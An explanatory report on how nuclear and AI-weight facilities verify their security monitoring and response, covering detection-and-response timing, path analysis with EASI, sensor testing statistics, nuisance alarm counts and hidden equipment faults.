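# Verifying that security monitoring and response work at high-consequence facilities

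## What a security system has to do and what it means to verify it

Sites that store weapons-grade uranium, run nuclear reactors or hold the most capable AI models depend on sensors, cameras, barriers, guards and response plans. Nuclear security specialists call this combination a physical protection system. Verifying such a system means showing with evidence that it would detect an attacker and that guards would stop the attack in time.

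Verification is difficult because attacks are extremely rare. People notice a broken pump because the water stops, but a broken alarm is silent, and so is a working one when nobody breaks in. Suppose that a site can expect one attempted intrusion in a thousand years. The chance of a year without an intrusion alarm is 99.9 percent if its sensors are perfect and 100 percent if they are all dead. Over thirty years, the chances are about 97 and 100 percent. Thirty years without an intrusion alarm is therefore very weak evidence about whether the sensors work, and it slightly favors the possibility that they are dead.

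Real alarm logs are seldom empty, because animals and wind set sensors off. These entries show that a device responds to something, but not whether it would respond to a careful person or whether anyone would then recognize that person as an intruder. Even a modest claim about a sensor requires many trials. According to *Gathering Performance Data*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, testers need 59 trials without a miss to be 95 percent confident that a device detects at least 95 percent of attempts. No site will ever collect 59 real intrusions, so the evidence has to come from deliberate tests.

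The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear cooperation, published guidance on how to verify a security system, *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, in July 2025, after circulating a draft to its member states. The guidance does not bind governments, but it represents an international consensus on good practice, and its vocabulary is useful well beyond nuclear sites.

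### One intrusion, step by step

If someone climbs a perimeter fence at night, the first step is sensing, in which a device registers a possible intrusion and sends an alarm to the central alarm station. *A State's Physical Protection Regime*, a workshop text on the IAEA's recommendations, defines this station as the installation for complete and continuous alarm monitoring, assessment and communication with guards, managers and response forces.

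Next comes assessment, in which a person or system establishes what caused the alarm, usually by looking at a camera image or by sending a guard. The operator may find a harmless cause, such as a fox or a loose sign in the wind, which makes it a nuisance alarm. If the operator can find no cause at all, it is a false alarm. Only when sensing leads to a correct assessment has the site detected the intruder, and for this reason the IAEA defines the probability of detection as a product:

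probability of detection = probability of sensing × probability of correct assessment

If a sensor registers 90 percent of intruders and an operator correctly judges 90 percent of the resulting alarms, the site detects 81 percent of intruders. If the camera on that stretch of fence fails and the operator judges only half of the alarms correctly, detection falls to 45 percent, even though the sensor works as well as before. Raising a sensor's sensitivity to catch more intruders also gives operators more nuisance alarms to judge, such as those set off by foxes, which can make their judgments less accurate. The Sandia slides describe sensor settings as a compromise between the probability of detection and the rate of nuisance alarms, and recommend the lowest sensitivity that still gives the required performance.

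The operator then has to tell the response commander, who sends the guards. Meanwhile the intruder must get through doors, walls and locks, which are there to cause delay. Interruption means that the responders reach the intruder before the attack is complete. For the IAEA, response time is the time needed to assess the alarm, communicate the result, dispatch the responders and travel to the right place.

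A hypothetical example shows how tight the timing can be. Suppose the barriers beyond the fence delay an intruder for eight minutes. After the fence alarm, assessment takes one minute, the call to the commander half a minute, dispatch one and a half minutes, and travel four minutes. The guards arrive after seven minutes, with one minute to spare. If a bad radio link adds two minutes, they arrive a minute too late. If the radio works but the fence sensor is dead, the first alarm might come from the last door, two minutes before the intruder finishes. The barriers and guards perform as well as before, but six of the eight minutes of delay have passed before anyone knows to respond.

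Once responders arrive, they must neutralize the attacker, which means stopping the attacker or causing the attacker to give up. Their success depends on their numbers, equipment, training and command, and on whether they reach the scene without taking losses.

The steps work in series, so a complete failure at any one of them can defeat all the others. Other parts of the system can compensate for a partial weakness. Thicker walls can make up for a longer drive by responders, and a second line of sensors can cover gaps in the first. But thicker walls can't make up for an operator who dismisses the alarm. The best-known case of alarms sounding and the response still falling short is the 2012 break-in at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Tests of separate parts can therefore all succeed while the system fails. The IAEA lists this as a drawback of testing single elements, because such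 tests, though cheap, repeatable and easy to score, do not cover the connections between elements.

### Faults that stay hidden

A latent fault is a failure that nobody notices until somebody tests the equipment or needs it. For example, a camera that has drifted a few degrees off its target can stay that way for months because it still delivers a picture, whereas a blank screen bothers the operator and soon leads to a repair order.

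How long a fault stays hidden depends mostly on how often the equipment is tested. The Sandia slides distinguish an operability test, a quick and frequent check that a device responds at all, from a performance test, which measures how well a device, person or system does its job against a stated standard. Their examples of operability tests for every shift cover metal detectors, X-ray machines and one quarter of a perimeter's sectors. On that schedule, a dead sector can go unnoticed for up to four shifts, or two on average if faults occur at random times. The IAEA recommends testing all protection equipment at least once a year. At a site that did only this minimum, a fault would stay hidden for six months on average. These figures assume that the test can reveal the fault. A tester who walks briskly through a sensor's field confirms that the sensor responds, but learns little about how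 it would respond to somebody moving slowly.

When a test finds a fault that will take time to repair, the site needs a compensatory measure, which is a temporary substitute such as a guard sent to watch the area a dead camera covered. The IAEA advises sites to choose these measures according to the possible consequences of the fault, to look for its root cause, and to repair the most serious faults first. It also treats a recurring weakness as a sign of a general problem, which managers should handle at a strategic level rather than device by device. Compensatory measures need checking too, because a tired guard in the rain may not be as good as the camera, and if the repair takes a year, the site depends on the substitute for that whole year.

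### Which attacker?

No security system stops every attacker, so a claim that one works must specify the attacker it works against. In nuclear security, the state does this in the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The description is based on judgments about the attacker's possible intent, motivation, capabilities and tactics. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, names two design basis threats, one for radiological sabotage and one for the theft or diversion of nuclear material that could be used in a weapon.

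Even a single sensor's performance rating depends on assumptions. The Sandia slides define the probability of detection as the likelihood of detecting an intruder under a well-defined set of conditions, including the intruder's size, way of moving, direction and speed. A 90 percent rating in a brochure is therefore of little use unless the brochure also states those conditions.

Perhaps the deepest limit on verification is that tests can show a site defeats the attacker in the official description, but not that the description is right. If a government describes too weak an attacker, its sites will do well. The IAEA asks evaluators to review their testing schedules when the threat description changes and to consider intelligence about real or planned attacks. This helps, but the tests still cannot check the judgment about who might attack.

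### Is the camera there, or would it help?

Evaluators can assess a site in two ways. One is prescriptive evaluation, in which an inspector compares the site with a list of specific measures set by the regulator. The inspector checks that the fence is as high as the rule requires, the site has a backup power supply, guards are at their posts, the logs are complete, and the operators have had their training. For a camera, the inspector confirms that the required model is in the required place and has been maintained.

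A performance-based evaluation begins with the attacker. The state sets an objective, such as a specified level of effectiveness against the design basis threat, and the operator has to show that the site meets it. For the same camera, the evaluator has to use tests, simulations and analysis to determine whether someone monitoring the screen at the end of a night shift would recognize a person in fog soon enough for the guards to get there.

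The IAEA considers the prescriptive approach effective for determining whether a site complies with its rules but limited for determining whether the protection works. Checklists are still useful because they are quick, two inspectors with the same list should reach the same result, and nobody has to stage an attack. A performance-based evaluation takes detailed planning, many people and a good deal of money, and the regulator needs staff who understand the methods well enough to catch a flawed test. The IAEA therefore bases the choice on potential harm, typically with a prescriptive approach for targets whose loss would do less harm and a performance-based or combined approach for those whose loss would do more.

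In the combined approach, the IAEA wants evaluators to complete the prescriptive check, and the operator to correct any problems it finds, before anyone runs the expensive tests. Otherwise, they might stage a mock attack only to learn that a required door was missing, which the prescriptive check would have shown.

The United States is moving further toward performance-based security regulation. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to replace decades-old prescriptive security requirements with performance-based ones. Its draft analysis estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing and spent-fuel storage, would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for industry. Two months earlier the NRC (2026) had voted to have inspectors assess a plant's overall security activities instead of a list of discrete requirements, using about half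 the resources. The commissioners also decided to phase out NRC-led mock attacks by 2028, after which the plants will lead them and the agency will observe (Nuclear News, *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs*, 2026).

In principle, the American shift to performance-based rules agrees with the IAEA's advice for high-consequence sites. But such rules are only as good as the evidence of performance, and the reforms give the companies being tested more responsibility for that evidence while the regulator spends less on oversight. The IAEA expects operators to do much of the testing under such rules, but warns that checking their work takes time and considerable knowledge. Much will therefore depend on how well the regulator's observers can judge tests they did not design.

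### The methods available

The IAEA sorts evaluation methods into five families:

| Family | Methods | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Checklists, observation, random sampling | An evaluator sits in the central alarm station and watches whether operators follow the procedure for assessing alarms |
| Tabletop | Exercises on a map, a scale model or a computer display | Players move small models of guards and attackers around a plan of the site |
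| Computer simulation | Simulation with people or with software in control of the figures; calculation for a single path | An analyst estimates the probability of interruption along one route |
| Performance testing | Laboratory tests of barriers and responders' equipment; tests of components and subsystems at the site; tests of resistance to force | Testers trigger a perimeter alarm and check that the station acknowledges and assesses it |
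| Response testing | Alarm response tests, limited tests of individual duties, force-on-force exercises | Responders move to a set position against the clock |

Every type of verification method has blind spots, and the IAEA recommends using several together. Even a full-scale test is usually partly simulated. For example, the organizers may simulate the sensors and barriers while the guards respond for real.

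The public evidence falls into seven groups. Calculations combine values for detection, delay and response to estimate whether responders would arrive in time. Equipment tests supply many of those values through repeated trials of sensors, cameras and alarms. Experiments on human watchers measure how reliably people notice rare events and judge them correctly. In a covert test, investigators or a red team (a group authorized to attack an organization to test its defenses) simulate an intrusion without warning the people being tested. In a force-on-force exercise, a mock adversary team fights the guard force with simulated weapons. Inspections, audits and performance indicators show whether a site follows its rules and track its record over time. Investigations of real break-ins reconstruct what each part of the system did. The IAEA uses such events to help decide what to test, but does not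 count investigating them among its methods.

### Why AI model weights belong here

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's data or training budget. A thief can also remove the developer's safeguards and share copies that the developer cannot get back. The weights of models with dangerous capabilities are therefore like other assets whose theft a society would want to prevent rather than investigate afterwards, and researchers have proposed graded security levels for them.

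The same chain applies to protecting data on a network, though the steps take different forms. For sensing, a program may flag an unusual transfer of data. For assessment, an analyst may work out whether an engineer had a good reason for the transfer. A cap on how fast data can leave the network may provide delay, and the response may be to cut a connection. The nuclear guidance applies only in part, because the IAEA leaves the assessment of computer security to other publications, except for attacks that combine a cyberattack with a physical one.

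Verification is harder for AI developers than for nuclear sites because an inventory cannot reveal that model weights were copied. A uranium store keeps accounts of its material, so an inventory can reveal a theft that every sensor missed. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so if a developer's monitoring fails, the theft may go unnoticed.

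## Calculating whether a site could stop an intruder

Analysts can estimate a site's chances of stopping an intruder before anyone stages an attack. Their main method, path analysis, combines detection, delay and response time into one number for each route to a target. The IAEA defines a path as an attacker's tasks in time order, such as crossing a fence, getting through a door and reaching a vault, together with the places where the attacker performs them.

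The analyst starts with a diagram of the site's areas and the fences, walls, doors and gates between them. A typical facility has hundreds of alternative routes to a target, according to Sandia National Laboratories (2007), and an attacker can travel each one in many ways. To limit the work, the analyst groups similar actions, so that one entry for the perimeter fence covers crossing it at any point. The analyst then assigns each layer on a route a probability of detection and a delay. An annex to the IAEA's 2022 draft suggests cautiously using the lowest detection probability and the shortest delay among the ways of passing that layer.

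For each layer, the analyst then calculates how much longer the attacker would need after setting off an alarm there. If that is longer than the response time, the alarm comes soon enough. The last layer where an alarm comes soon enough is the critical detection point. If an alarm comes only after that point, the attacker will finish before the responders arrive, though the alarm may help the police afterwards. Some routes have no critical detection point because even an alarm at the first layer comes too late.

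The responders interrupt the attack if at least one layer detects the attacker in time. It is easiest to calculate the chance that every layer up to the critical detection point misses, and subtract it from one:

probability of interruption = 1 − (1 − D₁) × (1 − D₂) × … × (1 − Dₖ)

Here D₁ to Dₖ are the detection probabilities of the layers up to and including the critical detection point. The responders also have to win, so the effectiveness of the whole system is another product:

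system effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

If a site interrupts 95 percent of attacks and its guards stop 80 percent of the attackers they reach, it defeats 76 percent. Both probabilities must refer to the same responders. A few guards on site may arrive quickly but lose. A larger force from outside would probably win, but its later arrival moves the critical detection point closer to the fence. The IAEA's draft therefore multiplies the two probabilities for each group's arrival time and uses the highest result.

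### An example with three layers

In an illustrative example, an attacker's route crosses a fence, a building wall and a vault door. The attacker needs nine more minutes after an alarm at the fence, six after an alarm at the wall and four after an alarm at the vault. The responders need three and a half minutes, so an alarm at any of the three layers would come in time. At each layer, sensing and correct assessment each have a probability of 0.9, so the probability of detection is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the probability of a miss is 0.19. The probability of a miss at all three layers is 0.19 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.007.

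| Condition | Detection at fence, wall and vault | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 | 0.993 |
| Dead cameras cut assessment to 0.2 at the fence and wall | 0.18, 0.18, 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Dead cameras cut assessment to 0.2 at all three layers | 0.18, 0.18, 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Cameras work, but responders need five minutes | 0.81, 0.81, too late | 0.96 |
| Responders need five minutes, and cameras are dead at the fence and wall | 0.18, 0.18, too late | 0.33 |

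Dead cameras at two layers lower the probability of stopping an intruder by about 12 percentage points, and slower responders lower it by 3. A manager who considered each problem separately might tolerate both. Together they reduce the probability to 0.33, because the dead cameras leave the site relying mostly on the vault alarm, and the slower responders arrive too late after it sounds. An evaluation of a site with several known faults therefore has to calculate their combined effect.

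### EASI and the problem of uncertain times

The example treats every time as exact, but guards may take three minutes one night and five the next. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, introduced a method that allows for this variation and was simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. The analyst enters the detection probability and delay for each task on one route, the response time, the typical variation in those times, and the probability that the alarm message reaches the responders.

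This approach gives each layer a probability that responders would arrive in time after detection there, instead of classing the layer as either in time or too late. The analyst multiplies that probability by the chance that the attacker is first detected at that layer, then adds up the results for all the layers.

An exercise in Sandia National Laboratories' *Path Analysis* (2011) shows how much variation in response times matters. A saboteur at a hypothetical reactor has to complete eight tasks. The response takes 146 seconds on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of 44 seconds. At the critical detection point the saboteur still needs 164 seconds, so the responders have 18 seconds to spare. The simple formula, with an allowance for lost alarm messages, gives a probability of interruption of about 0.78. EASI gives 0.54, because the 18-second margin is small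 compared with the variation in response times.

The exercise then adds improvements one at a time. Cutting the average response time to 90 seconds raises the probability to 0.88, and adding two minutes of delay at the target raises it to 0.99. Adding a vibration sensor to the inner fence after that leaves the rounded figure at 0.99. A site manager with a limited budget could therefore postpone buying the sensor.

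EASI analyzes only one route at a time, and according to the Sandia exercise, the chosen route may not be the weakest one. Later tools search a diagram of the whole site. One of them, Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, is a training program that finds the routes with the lowest probability of interruption.

### Simulations and tabletop exercises

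Path analysis does not show whether responders would defeat the intruders, so analysts also use scenario analysis, in which they write specific attack plans that fit the design basis threat and play them out. A tabletop exercise is inexpensive and lets players notice problems that formulas omit, such as a confused order or a locked gate, but the result depends on their judgment of each move. The IAEA also advises a simple timeline calculation, because a detailed simulation may be unnecessary if the calculation shows that responders cannot arrive in time.

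Some computer simulations play out an attack without human players. *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025) describes software that runs hundreds of simulated attacks, with chance affecting the decisions and actions of both sides. The share of runs that the defenders win is the estimate of system effectiveness. If the defenders win 450 runs out of 500, the estimate is 90 percent, with a random error of about three percentage points either way. That margin covers only random variation between runs. If the software contains the wrong delay for a door, adding more runs makes the estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

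People are particularly hard to model. According to Sandia National Laboratories (2015), developers of the early tools knew that the decisions of attackers and guards mattered, but did not know how to represent them and relied on basic rules that prescribed a response to each alarm. More recent projects aim for greater realism. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), for example, criticizes traditional analysis for relying on static models and tightly constrained field tests, and proposes an environment that combines a three-dimensional plant model with simulated networks, robots and human participants. More realistic models also have more inputs that have to be accurate. A British expert panel concluded in *Security modelling and simulation software to support risk decision-making* (2024) that such software could complement traditional methods, but that its value would depend on the competence of its users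 and the integrity of the software and data.

Different tools tend to give similar results. In a project that the IAEA reported in 2019, specialists applied one manual method and seven software tools to the same hypothetical nuclear power plant, and the results were generally consistent, though not identical. This is some evidence that the choice of tool matters less than one might fear. It is much weaker evidence that the results are correct, since all the tools relied on a description of the same plant and nobody could compare the results with a real attack.

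### Where the inputs come from

The best inputs come from testing the site's own equipment and people, as later sections describe. Analysts use models where a test would be dangerous, destroy a barrier or cost too much, and ask experts for estimates where no data exist. The IAEA recommends keeping a library of test results so that a reviewer can check the basis for each value.

Small errors in these values can have large effects. Suppose that sensing and assessment in the three-layer example are each 0.8 instead of 0.9. Detection at each layer falls to 0.64, and the probability of interruption falls from 0.993 to 0.953. The attacker's chance of passing all three layers rises almost sevenfold, from 0.7 to 4.7 percent. An expert's estimate of an operator's performance at four in the morning could easily be off by 0.1.

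Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson point out that the traditional method of estimating delay adds up the times for separate tasks and takes little account of uncertainty or of how people slow down when they perform many tasks in a row. Ignoring fatigue makes the estimate cautious, because a tired attacker takes longer, but ignoring uncertainty can make it too optimistic, as the reactor exercise shows.

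The values must also reflect the current condition of the equipment. The IAEA's 2019 report relies on routine maintenance and compliance checks to find broken components. If these miss a latent fault in a camera, the analyst will enter the value for a working camera and calculate how well the site would perform if it worked as designed.

### When one fault disables several layers

The most serious weakness of the simple formula is that it treats the layers as independent, so that a miss at the fence does not change the chance of a miss at the vault. Real layers often share a power supply, a computer network, an alarm station and the operator on duty. Engineers call the failure of several components from one shared cause a common-cause failure. According to a reliability manual from SaRS, the British Safety and Reliability Society, the probability of such dependent failures is not simply the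 product of the separate probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of a miss at each layer is therefore wrong when a shared fault can cause all the misses.

Suppose the alarms at all three layers travel over one network, and a fault keeps all of them from reaching the operators 5 percent of the time, or about 18 days a year. An analyst who treats this as a separate 5 percent problem at each layer gets a probability of interruption of 0.988. The correct average is 0.95 × 0.993, or 0.943. Although every individual value was right, the attacker's chance of getting through is more than four times what the analyst calculated.

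Reactor safety analysts have long dealt with this problem. O'Connor and Mosleh's *Extending the Alpha Factor Model* describes common-cause modeling as standard practice in many industries, and the NRC supports a database of such failures. By contrast, the basic path formulas in the IAEA's draft and the Sandia exercise have no term for a shared fault, so an analyst has to add it by hand, for example by repeating the calculation with the network down. Nobody had analyzed the equipment outages at Y-12 this way before the 2012 break-in.

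Gordon and Wyss (2005) argued that analysts needed ways to model how physical security interacts with the computers that increasingly run it. The IAEA now recommends evaluating scenarios in which an attacker has compromised the alarm network, including cases where operators unknowingly receive false data. An attacker who has compromised a shared network can choose when it fails, which makes the failure worse than a random fault.

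### Attackers choose, and some start inside

The IAEA measures a design by its most vulnerable path, and Sandia's 2015 notes assume that the attacker can find it. An average over all routes would mislead, because attackers do not choose routes at random. If the example site also has a service entrance with a single layer of detection at 0.81, the site's figure is 0.81 even if the main route scores higher. Path analysis covers only the routes on the diagram, so a tunnel that the analyst has forgotten does not lower the score.

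Attackers can also choose when to attack. The average of 0.943 for the site with the faulty network covers 347 good days and 18 days on which no alarm gets through, and an attacker who knows about the fault will choose one of those 18 days. The IAEA's draft therefore recommends analyzing different operating and weather conditions separately, and the same reasoning applies to known outages.

An insider, meaning someone with authorized access, may have passed most of the layers before doing anything suspicious. In one hypothetical case in the draft, a technician enters the protected area and then the storage room on legitimate business, so the analyst removes both layers from the calculation. If an insider at the example site is authorized to pass the fence and the wall, only the vault layer is left, and the probability of detection drops from 0.993 to 0.81, or to 0.18 if the vault camera is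 not working.

A patient insider might take small amounts many times, which gives the site more chances to notice. If each theft carried an independent 2 percent chance of discovery, the site would have an 87 percent chance of discovering the thief at some point during a hundred thefts. But the chances may not be independent. If the controls cannot detect this kind of theft, repeating it does not make discovery more likely. The draft's insider example avoids some of this false precision by having experts rate each step from very low to very high.

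### Ranking weaknesses when the numbers are doubtful

Defenders of path analysis can accept much of this criticism because they don't need exact absolute numbers. The IAEA considers the method useful mainly because it covers many routes at once and efficiently identifies the weakest. If an expert overestimates every operator by the same amount, all the routes will look more secure than they are, but the weakest will often still rank last. In the reactor exercise, a faster response would probably remain a better investment than the extra fence sensor even if several inputs were somewhat wrong.

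This is a good defense against errors that affect all routes alike, but not against shared faults, which can change the ranking. Compare the example route, with three layers on the faulty network, with another route that has two equally good layers on separate, reliable connections. The simple formula gives 0.993 for the first and 0.964 for the second, so a manager would strengthen the second. Including the network fault lowers the first route's figure to 0.943, making it the weaker of the two. Adding a fourth layer on the same network would raise that figure only to 0.949, while repairing the network would restore it to 0.993.

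## Testing sensors, cameras and alarm equipment

A path calculation needs values for a site's own sensors and cameras. Engineers get them by staging intrusions at several points in a device's life and counting the alarms. An acceptance test shows whether a new system meets its contract before the site takes it over. After that, the site runs frequent operability tests and less frequent performance tests.

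### From acceptance to routine testing

The US Army Corps of Engineers publishes an acceptance specification for military projects, *Electronic Security System Acceptance Testing* (2023). The installer first tests the whole system alone, then demonstrates it to a government representative, who can ask to see any test again. Operators then run the system for days in an endurance test and look for the cause of every alarm. The Corps suggests more than nine days for outdoor sensors, three to five for ordinary video and five to ten for video with AI analysis. On the last day the installer checks every device again, which should reveal any that failed during the run.

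The acceptance results also serve as a baseline. The NRC's *Perimeter Intrusion Alarm Systems* (Regulatory Guide 5.44, 1997) advises operators to record each sensor's initial settings or voltages so that they can notice deterioration. The Sandia slides on *Gathering Performance Data* make a related point about scoring tests. Testers who record only whether an alarm sounded won't notice a decline until the sensor starts to miss people, but those who measure signal strength can see the margin above the alarm threshold shrinking while the sensor still passes every trial.

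Operability tests are much simpler. For a door alarm, Sandia National Laboratories' *Performance Testing of Interior Detection Systems* (2012) recommends opening the door, checking that the correct alarm appears at the central alarm station, then closing the door and checking that the display returns to normal. This takes a minute or two and tests the switch, cable and display together. Sandia suggests doing it daily or weekly. A longer test every six months or every year covers the sensor's whole detection area and its protection against tampering. The testers also check where the furniture stands, since a new cabinet can block a working sensor.

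The following table sketches a program for five kinds of equipment:

| Equipment | Acceptance | Daily or weekly | Every six months or year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter sensor | Repeated staged intrusions, then days of alarm counting | One crossing of each segment | About 30 trials in each segment |
| Assessment camera | Check of every view by day and night | An alarm brings up a clear picture of the right place | An operator identifies a person anywhere in the view, including in poor light |
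| Tamper switches and line supervision | Check that each one raises an alarm | Review of any tamper or line warnings | Repeat of the acceptance check |
| Backup power | Switch to backup under full load | Check of battery charge and warnings | Run on backup for the full required time |
| Alarm display | Every device triggers the correct label and sound | The correct alarm appears during each sensor test | Timed test from alarm to assessment |

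A camera test should be timed and use a moving person. The NRC wants the alarm signal to bring up the picture immediately, and wants an intruder to need longer to run out of view than the operator needs to assess the scene. A clear picture of an empty fence doesn't show that either requirement is met. Methods for testing cameras are less developed than those for sensors. *Security Technology Testing and Evaluation Manual* (Aragon, Baum and colleagues, 2021), a Sandia guide to testing security equipment, leaves the measurement of assessment to a later edition and treats assessment as perfect when a sensor is tested alone. Much of the literature calls the result of a sensor-only test a probability of detection, but the test measures only sensing.

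Tamper switches raise an alarm when someone opens an equipment cabinet, and line supervision does so when someone interferes with the cable to the alarm station. Both have to keep working while authorized staff are in an area and its intrusion alarms are off. Backup power has to take over without losing alarms or creating false ones. The NRC guide calls for at least four hours of backup power at fuel facilities with the most sensitive nuclear material. A one-minute test shows that the system switches to backup power, but not that an aging battery would last four hours.

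### Why testers want thirty detections in a row

The usual standard for a high-security sensor is a 0.90 probability of sensing an intruder, at 95 percent confidence. According to Aragon and colleagues, a sensor meets this standard if it registers all 30 intrusions in a test of 30 staged intrusions.

A sensor that only just meets the standard detects exactly 90 percent of intruders. Its chance of detecting 30 in a row is 0.9 to the power 30, or 0.042, and a worse sensor's chance is even smaller. A sensor below the standard therefore passes less than 5 percent of the time, which is what 95 percent confidence means. Testers commonly use 30 trials, although 29 are enough, since 0.9 to the power 29 is 0.047.

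The resulting figure of 0.90 is a lower limit. A sensor that passes may register 99.9 percent of intruders, and 30 trials are simply too few to show it. The number of trials rises quickly with the standard and with each miss that the testers allow. The 0.90 and 0.95 columns below match the table that USACE publishes, and the same calculation gives the last column:

| Misses allowed | Trials for 0.90 | Trials for 0.95 | Trials for 0.99 |
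|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

At five minutes per trial, running 299 trials on one segment of fence would take a test team about 25 hours. But testers can conclude very little from a small sample. In an example from the *Gathering Performance Data* slides, a device works in four trials out of five. Its estimated success rate is 80 percent, but the testers can claim with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is at least 34 percent.

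Good sensors can also fail the test. One that registers 95 percent of intruders has only a 21 percent chance of passing 30 trials without a miss. At 99 percent, the chance is 74 percent, so on average, about five of a site's 20 such segments would fail. Testers therefore need a rule for what to do after a miss, and a lenient rule can undermine the standard.

The NRC advises testers to check the equipment after a miss and, if they find nothing wrong, to run ten more trials. They can then accept 39 detections out of 40, or 48 out of 50. If the number of trials had been fixed in advance, these results would give about 92 and 89 percent confidence that the detection probability is at least 0.90, below the intended 95 percent.

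Sandia National Laboratories' *System Integration Test Procedure (SITP)* (2008), written for a fiber-optic fence sensor, is more forgiving. It requires one trial at each of 30 points along the fence. After a miss, the tester may try twice more at the same point, and if both attempts set off the alarm, the miss counts as a detection. If misses occur at random, a sensor that detects 90 percent of attempts has a 98 percent chance of passing at each point and a 56 percent chance of passing at all 30. Without the retries, its chance of passing at all 30 would be 4 percent. Passing under this rule therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, a detection rate of only about 77 percent, although the procedure reports 90 percent. The test would still expose a spot where the sensor never works, and the retries keep a tester's mistake from failing a good sensor. But planning for 46 trials with one allowed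 miss would also tolerate a mistake, and a pass would still show 90 percent detection at 95 percent confidence.

### The conditions behind a rating

In training notes on sensors, Sandia National Laboratories (2015) warned that a detection figure is useless unless the testing criteria are well described. According to the notes, salespeople often quote 0.97, but the true figure depends on the site and the intruder's abilities. Sandia advises installing the equipment in an environment similar to the site's and testing it with people as capable as the expected attacker.

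Under the NRC guide, perimeter systems should detect anyone weighing at least 35 kilograms. The default test intruder in the USACE specification, used when a project has no design basis threat, weighs 80 to 85 kilograms. Thirty detections of the heavier person do not show that a sensor would detect the lighter one, although tests with either person could produce the same rating of 0.90 at 95 percent confidence.

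Testers also need separate trials for different ways of moving. For a hypothetical indoor sensor, Aragon and colleagues plan three trials at each of 11 distances and repeat those 33 trials for each combination of two postures and two directions, for a total of 132. Adding a second speed would double that to 264. Three trials are still too few to show much about how well the sensor works at a given distance. A sensor that misses half of all attempts at that distance would still pass all three trials one time in eight.

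The NRC instead recommends running all 30 trials in the most vulnerable part of each segment, using whichever ways of crossing apply there. This gives much stronger evidence about the weakest place if the testers have identified it correctly. Spreading the trials out is better for finding a weakness that nobody suspected. A careful acceptance test could use both methods.

To test the effects of weather, Aragon and colleagues first run a large set of trials in good conditions, then repeat a subset in rain, fog, dust or high wind and compare the matching trials. A sensor that fails in good weather needs no further testing. For high-security sites, they suggest spending about a tenth of the test budget on a deliberate search for weaknesses, although finding none does not prove that none exist.

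Published results from working sites are scarce, partly because agencies often classify details of serious weaknesses. Some test results are public, such as a sample chart in the *Gathering Performance Data* slides in which an indoor sensor's detection range varied more than fivefold with the direction of approach. Such results do not show how well sensors perform after years in the field.

### Counting nuisance and false alarms

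Staged intrusions show how often a sensor responds to people, but testers have to leave it running undisturbed and count its alarms to learn how often it responds to anything else. Aragon and colleagues recommend keeping the sensor at the setting with which it passed the staged intrusions throughout this count. Otherwise a vendor could demonstrate excellent detection at a high-sensitivity setting and a low alarm rate at another, without showing that the sensor can achieve both at the same setting.

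Counting a sensor's alarms can take weeks or months. A camera system records about five seconds before and after each alarm. A reviewer uses the video to identify the cause, then works out a daily rate for each cause, such as wildlife, wind or snow. These rates help designers predict how the sensor will perform at other sites. For example, a sensor that sends many alarms in snow may be a good choice for a desert.

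Limits on nuisance and false alarms vary between sources. The NRC's design goal is no more than one nuisance alarm and one false alarm per zone per day. Aragon and colleagues give a typical maximum for an outdoor sensor of three nuisance alarms and one false alarm a day, averaged over 30 days. A site with 30 zones and one sensor in each could average one alarm every 24 minutes under the NRC goal and one every 12 minutes under the other limit. Operators have to assess every alarm, and frequent harmless alarms can make them less attentive to real ones.

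Sites may also count nuisance alarms differently. USACE leaves out those caused by weather that is unusual for the area, such as a hurricane, because the installer could not have prevented them. That is fair to the installer, but operators still have to deal with those alarms, perhaps when visibility is poor. The NRC recommends collecting data for a full year after installation before setting a site's rates.

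Aragon and colleagues give much stricter typical limits for indoor sensors: three nuisance alarms and one false alarm in 100 days. If alarms occur at random, a sensor would have to go about 300 days without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that its false alarm rate is no higher than one in 100 days. The five-day endurance test that USACE suggests for a small indoor system is far too short to verify this rate for one sensor, though testers can pool the results of many identical sensors.

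A low alarm rate can also be a bad sign. A dead sensor produces no nuisance alarms, so a segment that suddenly becomes quiet is worth testing. A failed camera can raise the false alarm rate even when the sensor works, because an operator who can't see that a fox caused an alarm will log it as a false alarm instead of a nuisance alarm. Aragon and colleagues note that false alarms are also called unknown alarms, because an intruder might be causing them.

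### How long a failed device stays out of service

A device with a latent fault stays out of service until a test reveals the fault and a technician repairs it. If failures occur at random times, the average failure happens halfway between two tests. This gives a useful approximation for equipment that fails rarely compared with how often the site tests it:

share of time out of service ≈ failure rate × (half the test interval + repair time)

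Take a camera that fails once in two years, or 730 days. With weekly tests and one-day repairs, each failure costs 3.5 + 1 = 4.5 days, and the camera is out of service for 4.5 ÷ 730, or about 0.6 percent of the time. Other schedules give very different results:

| Test interval | One-day repairs | Ten-day repairs |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| One month | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Six months | 13% | 14% |

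A site with 50 such cameras would usually have none out of service on the best of these schedules, but about seven out at any time on the worst. On the worst schedule, an analyst who used the value for a working camera in a path calculation would be wrong about one time in seven.

The table can also help a manager decide what to improve. At a site that tests every six months, faster repairs hardly matter, because nearly all of the lost time passes before anyone knows about the failure. At a site that tests weekly, cutting repairs from ten days to one reduces the lost time by two-thirds. The risk also differs between the two periods, because the site can send a guard as a compensatory measure during a repair but not before a test reveals the failure.

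The formula does not cover functions that the test never exercises. Such a function can stay broken indefinitely, however often staff run the test. The camera tests at Y-12, for example, checked only that a video feed was present.

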